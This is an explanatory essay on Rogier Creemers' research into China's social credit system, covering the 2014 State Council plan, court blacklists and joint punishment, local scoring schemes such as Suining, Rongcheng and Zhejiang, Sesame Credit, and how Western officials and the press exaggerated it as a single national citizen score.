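# Rogier Creemers on China's social credit system and how the West has portrayed it

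## The 2014 plan, Creemers' translation and the first press reports (2002 to 2017)

The social credit system is the Chinese government's collective name for programmes that record whether people, firms and public bodies follow rules and keep promises, and that reward or penalise them accordingly. Many people outside China think it is a single system that collects data on every part of a citizen's life and produces one score governing what they may do. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and governance at Leiden University in the Netherlands, has argued since 2018 that this picture is largely wrong. A few years earlier, he had translated the government's 2014 plan into English, and several of the first Western reports of a national citizen score relied on his translation, his comments, or both.

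Creemers works mainly from documents. He edits *China Copyright and Media*, a website of translated Chinese laws and policy papers, and co-founded DigiChina, a related project on technology policy. Few foreigners read much of what Chinese ministries publish, so reading it closely reveals things that others miss. The weakness of this method is that plans record what officials want, and the results may not be visible for years.

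### Why Chinese leaders wanted it

*Xinyong*, the word for credit in the Chinese name *shehui xinyong tixi*, has a broader meaning than the English word. It covers both a borrower's ability to repay and trustworthiness in general, so a factory that sells fake medicine, a student who plagiarises a dissertation and a debtor who ignores a judge's order have all damaged their credit. Officials pair it with two moral terms, *chengxin* (sincerity) and *shixin* (untrustworthiness).

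The policy was a response to a market economy that had developed faster than its laws. In *Social Credit And Digital Governance*, a report for the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, Creemers (2020) wrote that China's leaders saw debtors failing to pay, losing parties ignoring court decisions and traders selling counterfeits, and feared that the resulting distrust would stunt growth. Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden, adds corporate fraud, official corruption and food scandals to the list. In 2008, for example, infant formula adulterated with melamine killed six babies and put 54,000 others in hospital. Banks, meanwhile, had lent mostly to large enterprises, many of them state-owned, and knew little about individuals or small firms. The People's Bank of China (PBOC), the central bank, set up a Credit Reference Center in 2006, and by 2012 credit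 reports of some kind existed for 280 million citizens, though their quality was uncertain.

The idea of a wider system came from Lin Junyue, a sociologist whom Chinese media often call the father of social credit. Lin proposed information platforms that would combine data on individuals and businesses, with rewards and punishments for their conduct. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, took up the idea in a speech in 2002. The national government took no concrete steps until 2007, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published initial guidelines and set up a joint conference of ministries under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. Some cities moved sooner. Hangzhou began its own scheme in 2002, with 69 government departments taking part, and it rated the performance of civil servants as well as covering commerce.

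The purpose widened in October 2011, when, amid anger on social media about corruption, a plenary meeting of the Communist Party called for a credit system that would foster sincerity in social and political life as well as in business. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court issued rules for publishing the names of people who had not complied with a judgment, the forerunner of the blacklists that later became the system's best-known feature. Later that year, seven months before the 2014 plan, the Party's Central Committee put one sentence on social credit into a long decision on economic reform. Minxin Pei observed in China Leadership Monitor that few people noticed it at the time.

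### What the plan contained

The State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014) bears the date 14 June 2014. The public saw it on 27 June, the day of Xinhua's *China outlines its first social credit system* (2014). It set five objectives for 2020:

- a framework of laws, regulations and standards;
- systems of "credit investigation", meaning the collection and reporting of credit records, that cover all of society;
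- government supervision based on those records;
- a working market in credit services;
- complete mechanisms for rewarding those who keep trust and punishing those who break it.

The four domains were government administration, commerce, social services and conduct, and the courts. Government came first, and the State Council called officials' sincerity the crux of the project. Much of the text is about trades and professions, from coal mines and fireworks makers to tax advisers, travel agencies and vets.

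Several passages, however, concern ordinary people and could alarm a foreign reader. The State Council wanted credit records for every natural person in the country. It wanted agencies to evaluate internet users' online behaviour and "record their credit rank", to blacklist people for serious online offences, including rumour-mongering, and to share the results widely. It promised rewards for informants. Agencies and regions were to combine their penalties so that those who broke trust would "meet with difficulty at every step". None of these passages calls for a single number that sums up a citizen, but the references to ranks and evaluations gave readers some grounds to expect scores.

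The NDRC and the PBOC, which ran financial credit reporting, led the work together. The government also brought in the Party's anti-corruption and propaganda bodies, the commission that oversees internal security, the Supreme People's Court and the state prosecutors. Creemers later interpreted this expansion as a sign that a tool for building trust in the market had become one for improving compliance with rules in almost every sphere. He also came to see the plan more as an attempt to reconcile many existing local schemes than as an order from the top.

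### From translation to headline

Creemers posted his translation on his website under the plan's own date, but he must have posted it later, because the text was not yet public that day. An archived copy of the State Council plan from his site is marked as updated on 25 April 2015. Western reports began to spread at about the same time.

One of the earliest press reports appeared in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. A forum post of 5 May, *China announces it is scoring its citizens using big data* (2015), reproduced the report's opening claim that China was building an electronic system to score the behaviour of each of its 1.3 billion citizens, and that from 2020 every adult would have a "credit code" alongside an identity card. The reporter contrasted this with the Chinese press, which had presented the system as mostly financial, and credited Creemers' study with showing the larger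 ambition.

His own remarks were somewhat similar. In passages quoted in Techdirt's *The Great Database of China*, Creemers called the system a deliberate effort to promote "socialist core values" such as patriotism, hard work and respect for the elderly. He said "you might need a certain score to get a specific job". He also expected citizens to do some of the rating. They might rate a doctor or a professor, as Americans already did, and give a polluting company a bad mark.

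The "credit code" in *de Volkskrant* was probably a misunderstanding. The State Council had ordered uniform codes for people and organisations, and Creemers, in an interview with Digital Asia Hub (2017), described the scheme as a national system of unique identification, which China had never had for businesses. The newspaper described the identifying code as if it were also a grade, so that a person could lose a job, a home or a business loan over a "bad" one.

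By the end of 2015, English-language reporters were treating the citizen score as fact. The Los Angeles Times' *China prepares to rank its citizens on ‘social credit’* described a database that would rate every citizen by 2020, with no way to opt out, and quoted the plan in Creemers' translation. An article in The Conversation, which Fortune (2015) also ran, said that all 1.3 billion citizens would get a score and drew on the "recently translated" plan. Beato (2016), in *Yelp, But for People*, an essay in the magazine *Reason*, cited Creemers' translation as the source for a "numerical rating for individuals" based on financial transactions, criminal records and social media behaviour. The plan's passages on individuals describe records, ranks and blacklists. Reporters inferred a single number from them, an interpretation Creemers had partly supported in *de Volkskrant*.

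Even then, he was not uniformly alarmed. He told the Los Angeles Times that much of the data gathering was meant "to overcome horrible problems of bad government", citing pollution, unsafe food and poor health care. He granted that the state would have many chances to abuse the data, but thought it was basic politics for a ruling party to try to please the public. He was more flippant elsewhere. An article that VRROOM republished as *In China, Big Brother Has Big Plans To Rate Citizens* quotes him comparing the system to "Yelp reviews with the nanny state watching over your shoulder".

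On 21 October 2016, the Washington Post published the fullest version of the frightening story, *China's plan to organize its society relies on 'big data'* (Denyer, 2016). Denyer asked readers to imagine a government that monitors everything a person does and gives them a single score for trustworthiness, and wrote that this "could be China by 2020". He also noted that the government had not announced how it would compile or weight any scores. Creemers told him that Chinese politics always holds out an idealised future, and that new means of collecting and processing information had left "much less distance between the loftiness of the party's ambition" and its hypothetical ability to act on it. But he also said that producing an actual score and extending it to 1.3 billion people "would be a huge challenge", both technically and politically, and suggested that the party might be taking on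 more than it could manage.

### Suining as a preview

Denyer's example of what the future might hold was Suining, a poor county in Jiangsu province that had tried scoring its residents in 2010. According to Knight's thesis, which has a more detailed account, local officials blamed the county's weak economy partly on the character of its people, whom a book from the county Party committee described as "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious". The officials surveyed residents in 2008, revised their plan 19 times, and settled on 29 acts that would raise or lower a person's score.

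Everyone began with 1,000 points, according to Knight; Denyer gave 1,000 as the maximum. Residents lost 20 points for a minor traffic offence and 35 for breaching the one-child policy or selling counterfeits. They lost 50 each for running a red light, drunk driving, bribery, neglecting elderly relatives, taking part in a "cult" and blocking the entrance to a government office, and 100 for making a false accusation online. A national honour added 100. Each quarter the county turned the totals into grades, with an A for more than 970 points and a D for fewer than 600. Starting from 1,000, a resident with nothing to offset the deductions would lose the A grade after one 35-point offence and fall to a D after nine 50-point offences. People with an A could expect help in starting a business and preference when they applied to join the Party, the army or the government. Those with a D could expect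 no official support or official employment.

The scheme drew criticism within weeks. In March 2010 officials published the first results early, to stir up interest, and printed names, addresses and scores on the front page of the local newspaper. They then invited reporters from *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper known for its investigations, who wrote a scathing account. Critics across China compared the grades to the "good citizen" certificates that Japanese occupiers issued during the war, and residents objected that citizens ought to be grading officials. The county told state media that it had dropped the A-to-D grades but would keep recording scores. Knight found that the county also removed some deductions and kept the details from the press. English-language reports that Suining closed the scheme are therefore wrong.

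Suining is weak evidence of what the national system would look like. A county government designed the scheme four years before the State Council issued its plan, and Knight could not determine whether it was a deliberate trial or a local administration acting on its own. Jiangsu did draw on the experience when it built its provincial system, which became a model for others. The episode best supports Denyer's own point that public dislike of being graded could force Chinese officials to retreat.

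### Creemers' own analysis in 2016 and 2017

Creemers' longer writings of these years are more careful than his newspaper quotations. He presented *Disrupting the Chinese State* (Creemers 2017), a paper on how digital technology was changing Chinese government, at Leiden in May 2016 and posted it online the following year. It later appeared in the journal *Asiascape: Digital Asia*. He argued that a "strategic public-private nexus" was forming at the centre of the state, in which leaders used the large private internet companies to make up for the bureaucracy's failings. He also argued that big data would improve the state's ability to monitor citizens, businesses and its own officials, with social credit as a leading example. Beijing has long struggled to learn what happens in distant provinces, and data sent straight to the centre could make this easier.

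But he cautioned that as digital methods became routine, the old faults of Chinese administration, such as fragmentation and the poor flow of information between agencies, would probably reappear online. In the first version of the abstract, Creemers also saw the potential to "radically disrupt China's information order". The abstract of the journal version, *Disrupting the Chinese state*, omits that phrase but keeps the warning.

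Creemers described the practical difficulties in August 2016 in ChinaFile's *Is Big Data Increasing Beijing’s Capacity for Control?*, a written exchange among specialists. Mirjam Meissner, who opened it, predicted an all-encompassing surveillance system with internet companies as willing partners. Creemers replied that the idea was old, that governments everywhere bungle large computer projects, and that this one was unusually large. Shanghai alone had listed more than 1,200 kinds of information to enter, about 1,000 of them on businesses, and data from private online platforms was to be added. Somebody would also have to decide how much each kind of behaviour should count, which the Party had never worked out even for its own officials. He expected partial successes, such as closer scrutiny of doctors and teachers, and wondered whether the whole system might be better described as a "somewhat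 more banal Weberian expansion of the bureaucracy", after Max Weber, the sociologist of administration.

A year later Creemers had formed the main element of his later view. He told Digital Asia Hub that the working part of the system was a blacklist of people who had lost in court and refused to comply. The blacklist barred them from aeroplanes and luxury hotels, and it involved no measurement: "you are either in or out".

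Some of what he said in 2015 and 2016 nevertheless conflicts with what he argued from 2018 on. He had said that a job might require a certain score, but he wrote in his 2020 report that no scoring of individuals exists at the national level. He had expected citizens' ratings of one another to feed the system, but later wrote that reports from private parties do not enter it without government verification. He had also expected the authorities to add data from private platforms, but in the 2020 account such data plays no part and the system relies almost entirely on government databases. He had seen a potential for radical disruption, but in *China's Social Credit System* (Creemers 2018) he called the system a "relatively crude tool". His early statements were mostly forecasts about a plan with years still to run, and he had hedged several of them. He did not have to revise his doubts, which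 date from 2016, about whether the state could score a whole population.

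## The 2018 paper: many programmes, blacklists and little automation

In May 2018 Creemers posted *China's Social Credit System: An Evolving Practice of Control* on SSRN, a website where academics share papers. Readers have since downloaded it nearly 35,000 times. Creemers wrote that scholars had not yet examined how the system was organised, so he set out to establish what the government wanted from it, how officials thought about the problem, and which mechanisms they were using. He covered the system's history, the institutions in charge, its progress in Beijing and in the provinces, and the role of private companies.

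Creemers concluded that social credit was an "ecosystem of initiatives" with a similar logic, and that it was a mistake to imagine one integrated machine for social control. Officials hoped to use big data and artificial intelligence, but what they had built by 2018 was still a "relatively crude tool". He acknowledged that this might change.

As usual, Creemers relied mostly on official documents. In *The social credit system*, a MERICS interview about the paper, he defended this approach against colleagues who prefer statistics and fieldwork. He argued that the Communist Party has to tell its nearly 90 million members what it wants, so its documents are informative even when outsiders dismiss them as propaganda. He advised researchers to ask who wrote a document, where its terms came from and when senior leaders took them up.

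### An old idea of government

Creemers used history to explain why Chinese officials treat an unpaid debt as a moral failing. He told MERICS that for some two thousand years, Chinese governments have considered the moral education of the people part of their job. Individuals comply with the state's version of what is right rather than working it out for themselves. According to extracts from the paper in *Creemers2018ChinaSCS*, a set of student reading notes, rulers had long used moral standards to justify closer monitoring of local officials and deeper control of villages and neighbourhoods. He wrote that social credit "fits squarely in this tradition".

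In his 2020 report for Gavekal, Creemers contrasted social credit with the class labels that Mao Zedong's government gave people in the 1950s. People could do little about those labels, whereas under social credit they can improve their standing by behaving better.

The paper gave a more troubling account of the system than its reputation as a debunking suggests. *Does China Have a Social Credit System?*, a commentary by plagueonbothhouses that is hostile to the system, quotes passages from it. In them, Creemers wrote that the system's fundamental objective was "cybernetic mechanisms of behavioural control", by which he meant monitoring people so that they automatically face the consequences of their actions. He also wrote that rewards and punishments were to depend on whether an action was moral as well as whether it was lawful. He thought the Party's ambitions were large but its existing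 tools were poor.

### From an official finding to a blacklist

The process starts with an ordinary decision. A tax office finds that a firm has cheated, for example, or a court rules against a debtor. Nobody can go on a blacklist without a prior judicial or administrative decision, Creemers wrote in 2020, and some lists also require aggravating circumstances. In opinions on joint punishment that Creemers translated, the State Council (2016) set out four groups of serious cases:

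- dangers to health and safety, such as unsafe food or drugs;
- offences against fair markets and social order, such as tax fraud, unpaid wages and false advertising;
- refusal to carry out a court judgment or an official decision;
- refusal of national defence duties, including military service.

The second group is elastic, since it also takes in "grave destruction of the communication order in cyberspace".

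The agency's record then goes into a shared database. Chinese departments had long kept separate files, so one regulator might not know that another had caught the same company, and a convicted criminal could escape enforcement by moving to another province. The National Credit Information Sharing Platform was meant to solve this by attaching every record to a single identifier, which is a social credit code for a business and an ID number for a person. Anyone can search the public records on a website called Credit China.

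A catalogue that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) issued in 2016 listed about 400 categories of information for the platform, about 80% of which concerned businesses. More than 40 regulators were to supply the data, along with institutions such as the Supreme People's Court. Some of it was neutral, such as licences and addresses, and some was favourable, such as awards. Negative entries could be as minor as late returns of library books, which the Ministry of Culture reported. The database held no explicitly political information, such as whether someone belonged to the Party. The NDRC's *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》的说明* (2025), a note on a newer catalogue, sorts the information into 13 classes and bars agencies from adding anything else unless a law or central policy permits it.

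In practice the sharing was patchy. Provinces and cities published their own catalogues in their own formats, so in 2020 the central and local databases still did not fully work together. Creemers found that officials in many places compiled the information by hand on paper.

For serious cases the next step is a blacklist. Each ministry runs its own, in consultation with the NDRC, and no score determines who goes on it. In *China’s ‘Social Credit System’ Isn’t What It Sometimes Seems*, a short summary of the paper, Creemers (2018) put the number of national lists at over a dozen. By 2020 there were several dozen, covering subjects from tax fraud and mishandled pollutants to bad behaviour on trains.

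In the joint punishment that follows, the agency that made the finding names the offender, and other agencies impose whatever penalties they control. A blacklisted firm may face more inspections and lose access to permits, subsidies and government contracts. In Jiangsu it may also pay more for electricity. Officials can also blacklist executives they hold responsible. These penalties are added to the original fine or sentence, and Creemers stressed that the government intends the total to be out of proportion to the offence.

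Redlists use the same mechanisms to reward people and firms, but they have developed more slowly. In 2020 Creemers found only two at the national level, one for taxpayers with an A grade and one for businesses that the customs service had certified. Firms on the customs list get fewer inspections and faster clearance. Other agencies may also give redlisted firms preference for land, loans and government contracts.

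Firms also have a national rating, which individuals do not. The government introduced it in 2019, and according to Creemers it covered 33 million enterprises in four classes: excellent, good, medium and poor. The consequences are mild. Officials offer briefings and training to firms rated medium and tell local governments to watch those rated poor closely. Ratings for a particular industry or place take precedence over the general one.

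### What happens to someone who ignores a judgment

If a court orders a man to repay a loan and he has the money but refuses, the court can add him to its online blacklist. Cao (2026) reports in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* that the list shows the public his name and part of his identity number.

His other restrictions come from a memorandum that the Supreme People's Court signed with 43 other institutions in January 2016. *Supreme People’s Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors*, from Supreme People's Court Monitor, sets out the memorandum's 32 measures. The signatories included the central bank, the police, the Communist Youth League and the national railway company. Under the memorandum and later practice, the man cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets. He also faces limits on buying property, joining tour groups, staying in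 hotels with four or more stars, and sending his children to expensive private schools. Government bodies should not hire him, and state-owned companies should not make him a director. Banks must consider the listing before they lend to him, and the police can stop him from leaving the country.

Private companies have to help. Hotels need to know whom to turn away, and Alibaba blocks high-end purchases. In Beijing's Chaoyang district, the security company Qihoo 360's app warns users when a person on the local court's list calls. Creemers told MERICS that the official logic is that someone who has not paid a judgment should not have money for expensive flights and hotels.

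The measures in the memorandum varied in strictness. The agencies agreed to "restrict" a debtor for some measures, which usually means to forbid, but for others they promised only to "consider seriously" or to review strictly. The Supreme People's Court Monitor wondered how front-line staff were supposed to do that. A judge in Hubei province wrote in April 2016 that the arrangements worked for banks and transport, but not yet for schools or travel agencies, and only in some of the richer parts of the country. He also questioned their legality, because only national law can limit a citizen's personal freedom.

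According to China Services Info's *Courts keeping tabs on those who remain in debt*, by March 2019 the court had published defaulters' details in 13.22 million cases and had agreements with 60 government bodies. Over three years, the restrictions had stopped defaulters from taking 19.41 million flights and 5.61 million rail journeys, though one person may account for many of these.

Even so, a determined debtor can get round it. Cao describes a man named Gu, from Jiangsu, who illegally bought air and high-speed rail tickets and took 25 trips abroad while under restrictions. Because his own bank account was frozen, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers. A court eventually convicted him. He could hardly have done this for so long if the state had been watching everything he did, so the case fits Creemers' description of a crude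 tool.

China Daily's *Courts strive to ensure compliance with rulings* (2025) reports that the number of people on the list fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, and fell again in 2025. A court official credited enforcement and the social credit system, but the drop could also mean that courts now list people less readily.

The debtor gets off the list by paying what he owes. The general rules of 2016 provided for this kind of credit repair, so someone who puts the matter right within a set period should no longer face joint punishment. Agencies also had to correct mistakes and suspend penalties while they checked a disputed record. But Creemers reported frequent complaints in 2020 that people had not learned they were on a blacklist, had no way to challenge the decision, or could not find out how to get off.

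### Points in Rongcheng and Zhejiang

The scores that foreign reporters wrote about do exist in some places. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, starts each resident at 1,000 points. In 2020, Creemers described its catalogue as having 150 ways to gain points and 570 to lose them. Residents lose 10 points for abusing a dog, 20 for gambling, 50 for failing to pay the fine for an unauthorised child and 100 for burying someone in an oversized grave. Their total puts them in one of five bands, and a low standing can rule out government jobs and contracts.

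Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, was developing a different method. Its card for individuals divides 1,000 points among five headings:

| Heading | Points | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 150 | Work-related infractions 100; loss of professional qualifications 50 |
| Keeping agreements | 150 | Tax compliance 100; credit commitments 50 |
| Obeying discipline and law | 400 | Administrative infractions 120; court judgments 140; presence on any blacklist 140 |
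| Economic activity | 180 | Judgments about loans 90; unpaid utility bills 90 |
| Social morality | 120 | Public welfare and philanthropy 40; administrative rewards 40; redlists 40 |

Most of these points depend on taxes, court judgments and official decisions, while philanthropy is worth at most 40. One failure can also count several times. The man who ignored a judgment over a loan could lose points for the judgment, for the loan and for being on a blacklist, up to 370 in total. The card gives only the maximum for each line, so his actual loss might be much smaller.

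Zhejiang grades residents in five broad groups. Those at the top may get free health checks and small interest-free loans. People with a C may lose welfare payments and access to public employment. Penalties for a D include borrowing restrictions and blacklisting.

That last penalty is hard to reconcile with Creemers' statement that blacklisting can follow only from a prior decision by a court or agency. It is also circular, since being on a blacklist lowers the score. Perhaps Zhejiang expected anyone with a D to already have such a decision against them, but as written, the rules could put someone on a list because of a low score alone.

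Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, independently supports Creemers' main point. Writing for the European University Institute, Daum found no mention of a social credit score in the 2014 plan or any other high-level document. A few dozen regions had scoring schemes, but he considered their effects nominal compared with the ordinary punishments for the same acts. That may be true of most of them, but losing welfare payments, as Zhejiang proposed, would not be nominal for a poor family.

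### One automatic step

In 2018, Creemers documented one step that a computer takes without an official. Departments keep lists of those whose misconduct deserves attention but is not serious enough for a blacklist, and a central system flags any name that appears three or more times. His 2020 report describes the rule for businesses. If three different sources report a firm as untrustworthy, it goes on a "Big Data Warning List" and inspectors examine it more strictly. Despite the name, the computer simply counts reports and does not predict what the firm will do next. Inspectors still have to visit the firm.

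Readers expected more automation partly because they confused social credit with surveillance, which Creemers treats as a separate system. Surveillance collects new information to find and manage people who interest the authorities. Social credit combines records the government already has and uses them to reward or penalise. The Sharp Eyes surveillance programme of 2015 aimed to put cameras in all "key public areas" by 2020. By one estimate China had 500 million cameras by then, or one for every 2.8 people.

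The police and propaganda authorities have only a limited supporting role in social credit. Creemers wrote in 2018 that the government has "much more targeted and scary tools" for dealing with separatism or subversion. He called social credit "not primarily" political, which leaves room for some political use. He also noted in his paper that Human Rights Watch and reporters had found that politically active people were blacklisted without proper notice or any apparent means of appeal.

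### Where his own examples disagree with him

Two general statements in Creemers' 2020 report are too strong for its evidence. One is that the system cannot create new offences and only adds penalties to existing ones. Yet he also reported that Zhejiang had planned to punish "malicious, frequent job-hoppers", and acknowledged that changing jobs often is not unlawful. A government that penalises people for something the law allows has in effect created an offence. His statement describes the national blacklists fairly well, but not what some local governments tried to do.

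Evidence from one city suggests that this was not an isolated example. *Assessing China's National Model Social Credit System* (2025), a Stanford University paper summarised by plagueonbothhouses, examines a north-eastern city of a million people under the invented name "Meritown". It counts 265 rules that punished residents and finds that existing laws and regulations already covered 66% of the offences. The other third, roughly 90 rules, extended the city's authority into moral and social life. This fits what Creemers wrote in 2018 about punishing immoral as well as unlawful conduct. By the paper's count, however, only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had such schemes, so most people did not live under one.

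Shenzhen and Rongcheng both gathered new data, although Creemers also stated that social credit does not. Shenzhen used facial recognition cameras to catch jaywalkers and punished them after five offences. Rongcheng collected reports from neighbourhood volunteers and from designated people in trades such as taxi driving. Officials had to verify the reports, which was a safeguard against malicious neighbours. The information was still new, because the government would have had no record to share without the cameras or volunteers. Creemers was more accurate in 2018, when he wrote that most of the information came from digitised government records and that some local trials also used facial recognition.

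In 2020 Creemers was also firmer than before that social credit excluded commercial data. In the earlier interview that MERICS published, he said that without an intelligence service or far more disclosure from Ant, the company behind the private score Sesame Credit, nobody could tell how much it shared with the government. The official catalogues are good evidence that shopping records have no formal place in a person's social credit file, but they don't show what Ant gives to the police or other agencies for other purposes.

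## The dispute over the dystopian portrayal, 2018 to 2021

The dystopian portrayal kept spreading after Creemers posted his paper. Five months later, on 4 October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence gave a speech at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, Pence (2018) said that by 2020 China's rulers aimed to introduce "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", which he called the "Social Credit Score". He also quoted a line from what he called its official blueprint, which he did not name, about letting the trustworthy "roam everywhere under heaven" while the discredited could hardly take a step. Social credit took up two sentences of the speech, which also covered trade, espionage and Chinese interference in American politics.

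Samantha Power, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, gave a more detailed version at Harvard on 4 February 2020. The Fairbank Center's event page, *Annual Neuhauser Lecture Featuring Ambassador Samantha Power* (2020), lists her subject as China, the UN and the future of human rights. In a passage that Creemers later quoted, she said that China was using artificial intelligence to process information on every citizen's movements, purchases, social media posts and religion, along with the records of family and friends. She said the government planned to keep updating the resulting score, which could determine people's access to jobs and social services, whether they could travel, and whether the authorities picked them up for "preemptive questioning".

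In a speech that appears in Naked Capitalism's *Soros Warns Against AI Promoted Surveillance and Authoritarianism* (2019), the financier George Soros predicted a central database of everything known about each person, and algorithms that would judge whether that person threatened the one-party state.

### Grounds for alarm

These speakers had some good reasons to worry. The 2014 plan had called for credit records on everyone and treated spreading rumours online as a breach of trust. The State Council went further in its July 2017 plan for developing AI, where it promised to combine AI and blockchain in "a new type of social credit system". *Rule of Trust* (2018), by the legal scholars Yu-Jie Chen, Lin and Liu, quotes this passage as a warning of what may come. Power was therefore describing something the government had said it wanted but had not built.

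Chinese citizens also have little protection if the state misuses such a system. The courts answer to the Communist Party, and the Supreme People's Court runs the broadest blacklist with partners that include the Party's propaganda department. Chen and colleagues found that China's data protection rules mostly stop companies and individuals from obtaining personal information illegally and do little to restrain the government. Anne Cheung and Yongxi Chen (2021), in *From Datafication to Data State*, add that the state is not subject to constitutional review, so a citizen might correct a wrong record but could not challenge the whole system.

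China's surveillance is real too. Human Rights Watch describes an "Orwellian high-tech surveillance state" in *China's Global Threat to Human Rights*. Under a programme called Police Cloud, the Ministry of Public Security reportedly links medical histories, supermarket memberships and delivery records to people's identity numbers, which also serve as their social credit codes. In Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs, the authorities have collected DNA, iris scans and fingerprints from Muslims and used predictive policing. Much of what Power said about purchases and pre-emptive questioning is closer to the truth about police surveillance than about the social credit system.

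### The errors Creemers found

In his 2020 report for Gavekal, Creemers answered Power by name and called the story "largely wrong, both in concept and in detail".

One error was the belief in a single national score. Creemers found no national scoring of individuals, and many of the consequences that people blame on a score come from a blacklist. At a 2019 hearing of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, for example, a speaker deplored "the inability to buy a plane ticket" because of a low score. The travel ban exists, but it applies to people on particular lists. Cheung and Chen counted at least 21 cities with local scores in May 2019. Most of these cities offered modest benefits for a high score and rarely specified punishments for a low one. The central bank's credit centre has also developed a score like the American FICO score, but it concerns borrowing.

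Creemers also rejected the claim about shopping and social media. He wrote that social credit uses no commercial data, so nobody loses standing by playing too many computer games. The belief about games probably began with an executive of Sesame Credit, who said that a person buying nappies would seem more trustworthy than one who played games all day. The company later denied that purchase choices affected its scores. But Creemers' denial was too sweeping, because Cheung and Chen report that the NDRC has agreements for several companies to contribute their clients' credit data to the national database. They do not report that this data includes purchases or posts, so Power's claim remains unsupported.

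Chen and colleagues agree with Creemers about artificial intelligence. Officials decided who went on a list, and computers stored and shared the records. In a 2018 interview with Asia Society Switzerland, Creemers said there would certainly be trials of AI to get better information, but in 2020 he thought the Party would probably never let algorithms take decisions away from its officials.

The last error was the idea that the state marks people down for the conduct of their friends or relatives. Creemers found no such rule. He told Serena Jung in 2019 that China still had nothing like *Black Mirror*, the British television series to which Fortune (2019) had compared the court blacklist. In the relevant episode, a woman becomes an outcast when her personal rating collapses. Relatives do suffer, however, from the ban on expensive private schools for defaulters' children. Courts in some cities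 have advised schools to check applicants' parents against the blacklist. Cheung and Chen call this "guilt by kinship" and compare it to the political campaigns of the 1950s to the 1970s.

Power was right that blacklisting can make people lose jobs and stop them from travelling, and his list of errors does not include those claims. She was wrong about how the state decides whom to punish and how many people are at risk.

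### How Sesame Credit caused confusion

China does have a score that is calculated by machine learning from people's spending and their friends, but a private company produces it. Chinese regulators had held back credit cards in the early 2000s, so Alibaba and Tencent, the two largest internet companies, built their own payment apps. The apps gave them a lot of data on consumers who often had no credit history, and both companies wanted to lend. In 2015 the PBOC allowed eight firms to develop credit ratings. The best-known rating was Sesame Credit, which Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, added to its payment app Alipay.

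Sesame Credit gives each user a score between 350 and 950. According to Creemers, it uses five types of data:

- how complete and accurate the user's identity information is;
- how many of the user's friends have high scores;
- the user's record of behaviour on the platform;
- how much the user spends on Alibaba;
- how much the user relies on the payment system elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues, citing Sesame's website, list the five as credit history, behavioural preferences, capacity to meet obligations, identity and social relationships. Creemers' list also covers identity, behaviour and friends, but it includes spending and omits credit history. Ant keeps the algorithm secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much each item counts.

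Some of these data are sensible evidence of reliability, since a user with a verified identity and reputable contacts is less likely to be a fraudulent bot. But people can also raise their scores by spending more with Alibaba, and some users have tried befriending high scorers. Creemers therefore regarded Sesame as part credit rating and part loyalty scheme.

Joining is voluntary. High scorers get easier loans, streamlined visas for some countries, and exemption from deposits at hotels, hospitals and rental firms. Some display their scores on dating profiles. Low scorers face no explicit penalty. In the Young China Watchers interview that MERICS published, Creemers compared them to airline passengers without a gold card, who cannot use the lounge.

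Creemers overstated the separation in 2020 when he wrote that Sesame and the government's system "had nothing to do with each other". In July 2015 Ant signed an agreement with the Supreme People's Court, under which the court gave Sesame its data on people who had defaulted on judgments. Chen and colleagues found that data moved only from the court to Sesame. A court listing could therefore affect someone on Alibaba's platform, but there was no sign that a Sesame score had put anyone on a court's list.

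The PBOC's response is good evidence that Sesame was not a model for a national citizen score. It refused to give any of the eight firms a permanent licence. Its regulators wanted a neutral rating that any lender could use, and saw a conflict of interest because each firm wanted to keep its data for its own lending business. In 2018 the PBOC instead led the creation of Baihang, a joint credit-rating company. Each of the eight firms held 8%, and an association under the central bank's control held the other 36%. Chen and colleagues expected that Baihang might bring AI scoring into the government's system. By December 2020, however, Ant and Tencent had refused to share their data, and Creemers described the effort as stymied.

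Creemers blamed Sesame for much of the press's talk of scores. He did not mention that he had told reporters in 2015 that a job might require a certain score.

### Whether the system is political

In the summary of his 2018 paper, Creemers argued that social credit was not primarily political. He called it "actually quite boring" because it mainly served to build trust in markets and everyday conduct and to monitor officials. The state did not need a new tool against separatism or subversion, he wrote, because it already had "much more targeted and scary tools".

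This is persuasive about people whom the state already wants to imprison. A flight ban adds little to a prison sentence or detention in a camp. But some officials did use social credit for smaller political purposes. In April 2018, a month before Creemers posted his paper, China's aviation regulator ordered 36 foreign airlines to stop referring to Taiwan as a separate country on their websites. It threatened to record those that refused as seriously untrustworthy. Most complied, and the White House called the order "Orwellian nonsense".

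Domestic examples include Rongcheng's rules, which penalised improper conduct by residents who petitioned the government, a common way for Chinese people to protest against officials. Another city in Shandong let people who scored well on an ideological training app exchange their points for cheaper loans. Officials were reportedly drafting a points system for foreign charities that would deduct 100 points for harming China's "unification, security and peace". MERICS's *The CCP sets the criteria for China's credit rating 'plus'*, an interview with the researcher Mareike Ohlberg, lists discouraging dissent as one of the system's uses.

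None of these cases shows that dissent was the system's main target. The disagreement is partly about what counts as political. Creemers himself told Young China Watchers that the system requires compliance with a "state-defined version of the good". Even when the offence is an unpaid bill, a ruling party that defines good conduct and punishes people for departing from it is exercising political power.

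By 2019 he was more concerned. He told Jung, in *This Is Probably the First Time* (2019), that draft rules on online content would create a credit system for internet platforms. This would take social credit into censorship, which he considered a more political area than any before. He was late in noticing this, given the order to the airlines the year before. He also told Jung what would change his overall view:

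- substantial evidence of large-scale data sharing with private industry;
- full integration at the national level, and exchange between national and local systems;
- a move beyond existing law, with the system making decisions of its own.

Parts of this had already happened on a small scale. The NDRC's agreements with companies dated from 2017 or earlier, and Henan province was treating students as untrustworthy if they passed the national examination and then turned down a university place, even though turning one down may not be illegal. Creemers was looking for much larger changes, but he did not say how large.

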